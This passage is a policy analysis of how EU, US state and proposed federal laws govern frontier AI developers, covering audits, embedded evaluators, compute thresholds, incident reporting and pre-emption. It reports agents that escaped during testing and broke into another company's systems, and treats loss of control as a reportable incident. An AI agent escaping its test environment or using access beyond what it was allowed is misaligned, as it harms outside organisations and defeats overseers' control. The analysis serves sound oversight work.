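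Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, post-market monitoring includes external evaluation and monitoring of use. The Commission is therefore also asking about duties that apply after release, although the incidents happened during testing. The escapes raise questions about three of the duties in Article 55: whether the companies had assessed the risk that an agent would escape, secured their models well enough, and reported the incidents without undue delay.

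In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports the Commission's response that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. It has not found that either company broke the law.

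### The research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply to these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents whether the Act applies as the open question in the case, and some lawyers argue that the exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

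Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it covers systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. If the exemption covered everything a developer did before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The companies could reply that it refers to risks that arise during development and cause harm after release, such as a dangerous skill learned in training. Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes by accident does not fit that definition well.

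The defence is much weaker for a model already on the market. If the developer in the running example tested its released model with a new hacking scaffold and the agent broke into another company, the developer could not easily claim that it ran the test before release. The Commission would therefore need to establish which models were involved and when the companies released them.

The exemption makes sense because researchers could do much less if every experiment carried the duties of a commercial release. But a company's most capable model is often one it has not released yet, and a broad exemption would leave the Commission with little power over that model even if it harmed people outside the company. A decision in the companies' favour would not affect the duties that apply after release.

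### Penalties and registration in the states

New York's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act allows these penalties only against large frontier developers, for four kinds of failure:

- not publishing or sending a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework
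- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not following their own safety framework

California's SB 53 limits its penalties in the same way and caps them at $1 million per violation. The penalty clauses therefore do not apply to the start-up with revenue of $80 million, even if it ignores its duties in both states. The developer with revenue of $2 billion earns $1 million in less than five hours. A lawsuit could still damage its reputation, and customers such as hospitals might ask why it broke a safety law.

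New York also prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must pay a share of the new office's costs, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement, or about $365,000 a year. This is a small sum for such a company, but the office can impose it without going to court.

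The office's power to add reporting requirements could matter more than its fines. The office could probably require developers to report test results that materially contradict their latest transparency report. The developer that had measured 52% would then have to disclose that result. A rule requiring new tests would be easier to challenge, because the law refers only to reporting and publication.

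In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had breached California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this and argued that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute illustrates a weakness of the law, which is that the attorney general has to show what a company meant by its framework before enforcing it, and vague wording makes this harder.

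### Audits and evaluators inside the companies

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires the audits annually from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can find failures that would otherwise become public only through a whistleblower or an accident. But if they only check whether a company followed its framework, they will not fault it for failing to test new scaffolds when it never promised to.

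Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

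These evaluators could notice within days that a new scaffold had made a model much more dangerous, whereas an annual auditor might discover it months later. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. They have similar access but less authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot fine Anthropic or make it withdraw a model.

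### Models below the compute thresholds

States can enforce these duties only for models their laws cover, and those laws do not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability.

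Suppose the developer in the running example trained an older model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a newer, better one with 9 × 10^25. The older model makes it a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to its frontier models, so it would not have to publish a transparency report for the newer model or report a critical safety incident involving it. If it published a system card for the newer model, the bans on false statements about the risks from frontier models would not clearly cover the card. The EU would still presume that both models carry systemic risk.

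Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders may therefore believe that a model is covered by the state laws when it isn't, and they can't tell from a system card whether the company had to publish it.

The problem will grow if developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take 9 × 10^25 next year and 3 × 10^25 the year after. Without any change in the law, a model with the same capability would fall below the states' threshold within a year and below the EU's in about three years.

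California's Department of Technology must make recommendations by 1 January 2027. These could address this problem, but only if the legislature acts on them. The legislature could lower the threshold to 10^25, but the law would then cover many harmless models. It could also add a capability test, so that the law would cover a model below the threshold if it performed as well on dangerous tasks as models above it. Companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them, but it would cover the most dangerous models.

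### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills from the summer of 2026 would create federal duties, but neither is law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It comes from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The other bill is Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, whose text dates from 23 June. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

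The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute threshold and much of their vocabulary, but divides developers into three groups:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
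| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The outside organisation would have to report at least every six months. It would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days if it determined, based on "new information" or "emergent model capabilities", that the developer no longer limited catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A public scaffold that made a model much better at hacking could lead to such a report, even if the model had not changed. The developer would then have seven days to tell the organisation how it planned to respond. This requirement comes closer than any current American law to a duty to reassess a model because of other people's tools, but it would apply only to the largest companies. The developer in the running example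 would not be covered if it had earned $6 billion over three years and spent $4 billion on AI development.

The bill would also clarify when a developer must publish a new transparency report. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary. Examples are a new feature, a new option to fine-tune the model and the release of its weights. Giving customers a command line could therefore require a new report. A scaffold built by a third party would not, because it does not change how the developer deploys the model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set more detailed criteria.

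The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally extend to fine-tuned copies and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not bind someone with no connection to them who ran a downloaded copy.

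Penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so an incident report filed ten days late could cost a developer up to $10 million. Unlike the states' penalties, these would also apply to small frontier developers.

### Reportable incidents in the two bills

The FRONTIER Act uses the states' four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause injury. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) allows seven days but covers far more. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as events, including near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious.

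| Situation, with nobody hurt | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals copy a model's weights | Report | Report |
| An agent under test breaks into another company's systems | Report if this counts as loss of control | Probably report |
| A public scaffold makes a model much better at hacking | No incident report | Report if the capability could pose serious risks to national security or public safety |
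| An agent nearly causes a serious incident and only luck prevents it | Only if another rule applies | Report if serious harm of a listed kind was reasonably likely |

Under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models to cover, using thresholds based on capability or other criteria. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore be covered. The bill also covers anyone who substantially modifies a covered model, for instance by fine-tuning it, if the Secretary determines that the change takes the model past a threshold. This wording seems flawed, because a covered model will usually have passed a threshold already, and a model just below the threshold is not covered, so the small software company that removed a model's refusals might escape the duty.

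This bill would encourage developers to report frankly by limiting how their reports could be used against them. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still act on the information to prevent harm, and victims could sue using other evidence. However, the limits might also prevent a state regulator from using a report to show that a company had ignored its own safety framework.

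### Pre-emption of the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A state could argue that a law already in force is not "new", but the ban on enforcement suggests that the bill would block existing laws too. States could still apply general laws, regulate the companies that use AI systems, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. State law could therefore still apply to the security company's use of its agent, but most of the developer's current duties to the states would end.

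Obernolte and his cosponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. Developers would follow one set of definitions and report to one office, and the federal duties would be stricter than California's in several respects. The earlier draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but the FRONTIER Act sets no end date for pre-emption.

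Permanent pre-emption is a greater risk because the bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If more models fell below 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring them under the transparency and incident rules, since the states would no longer have that power. New York would also lose much of its opportunity to require reports on capabilities that others add to a released model.

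The timing could also create a gap. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework, and the reporting system could take 180 days to set up, but the bill does not delay pre-emption. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules a year before the federal ones began. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.
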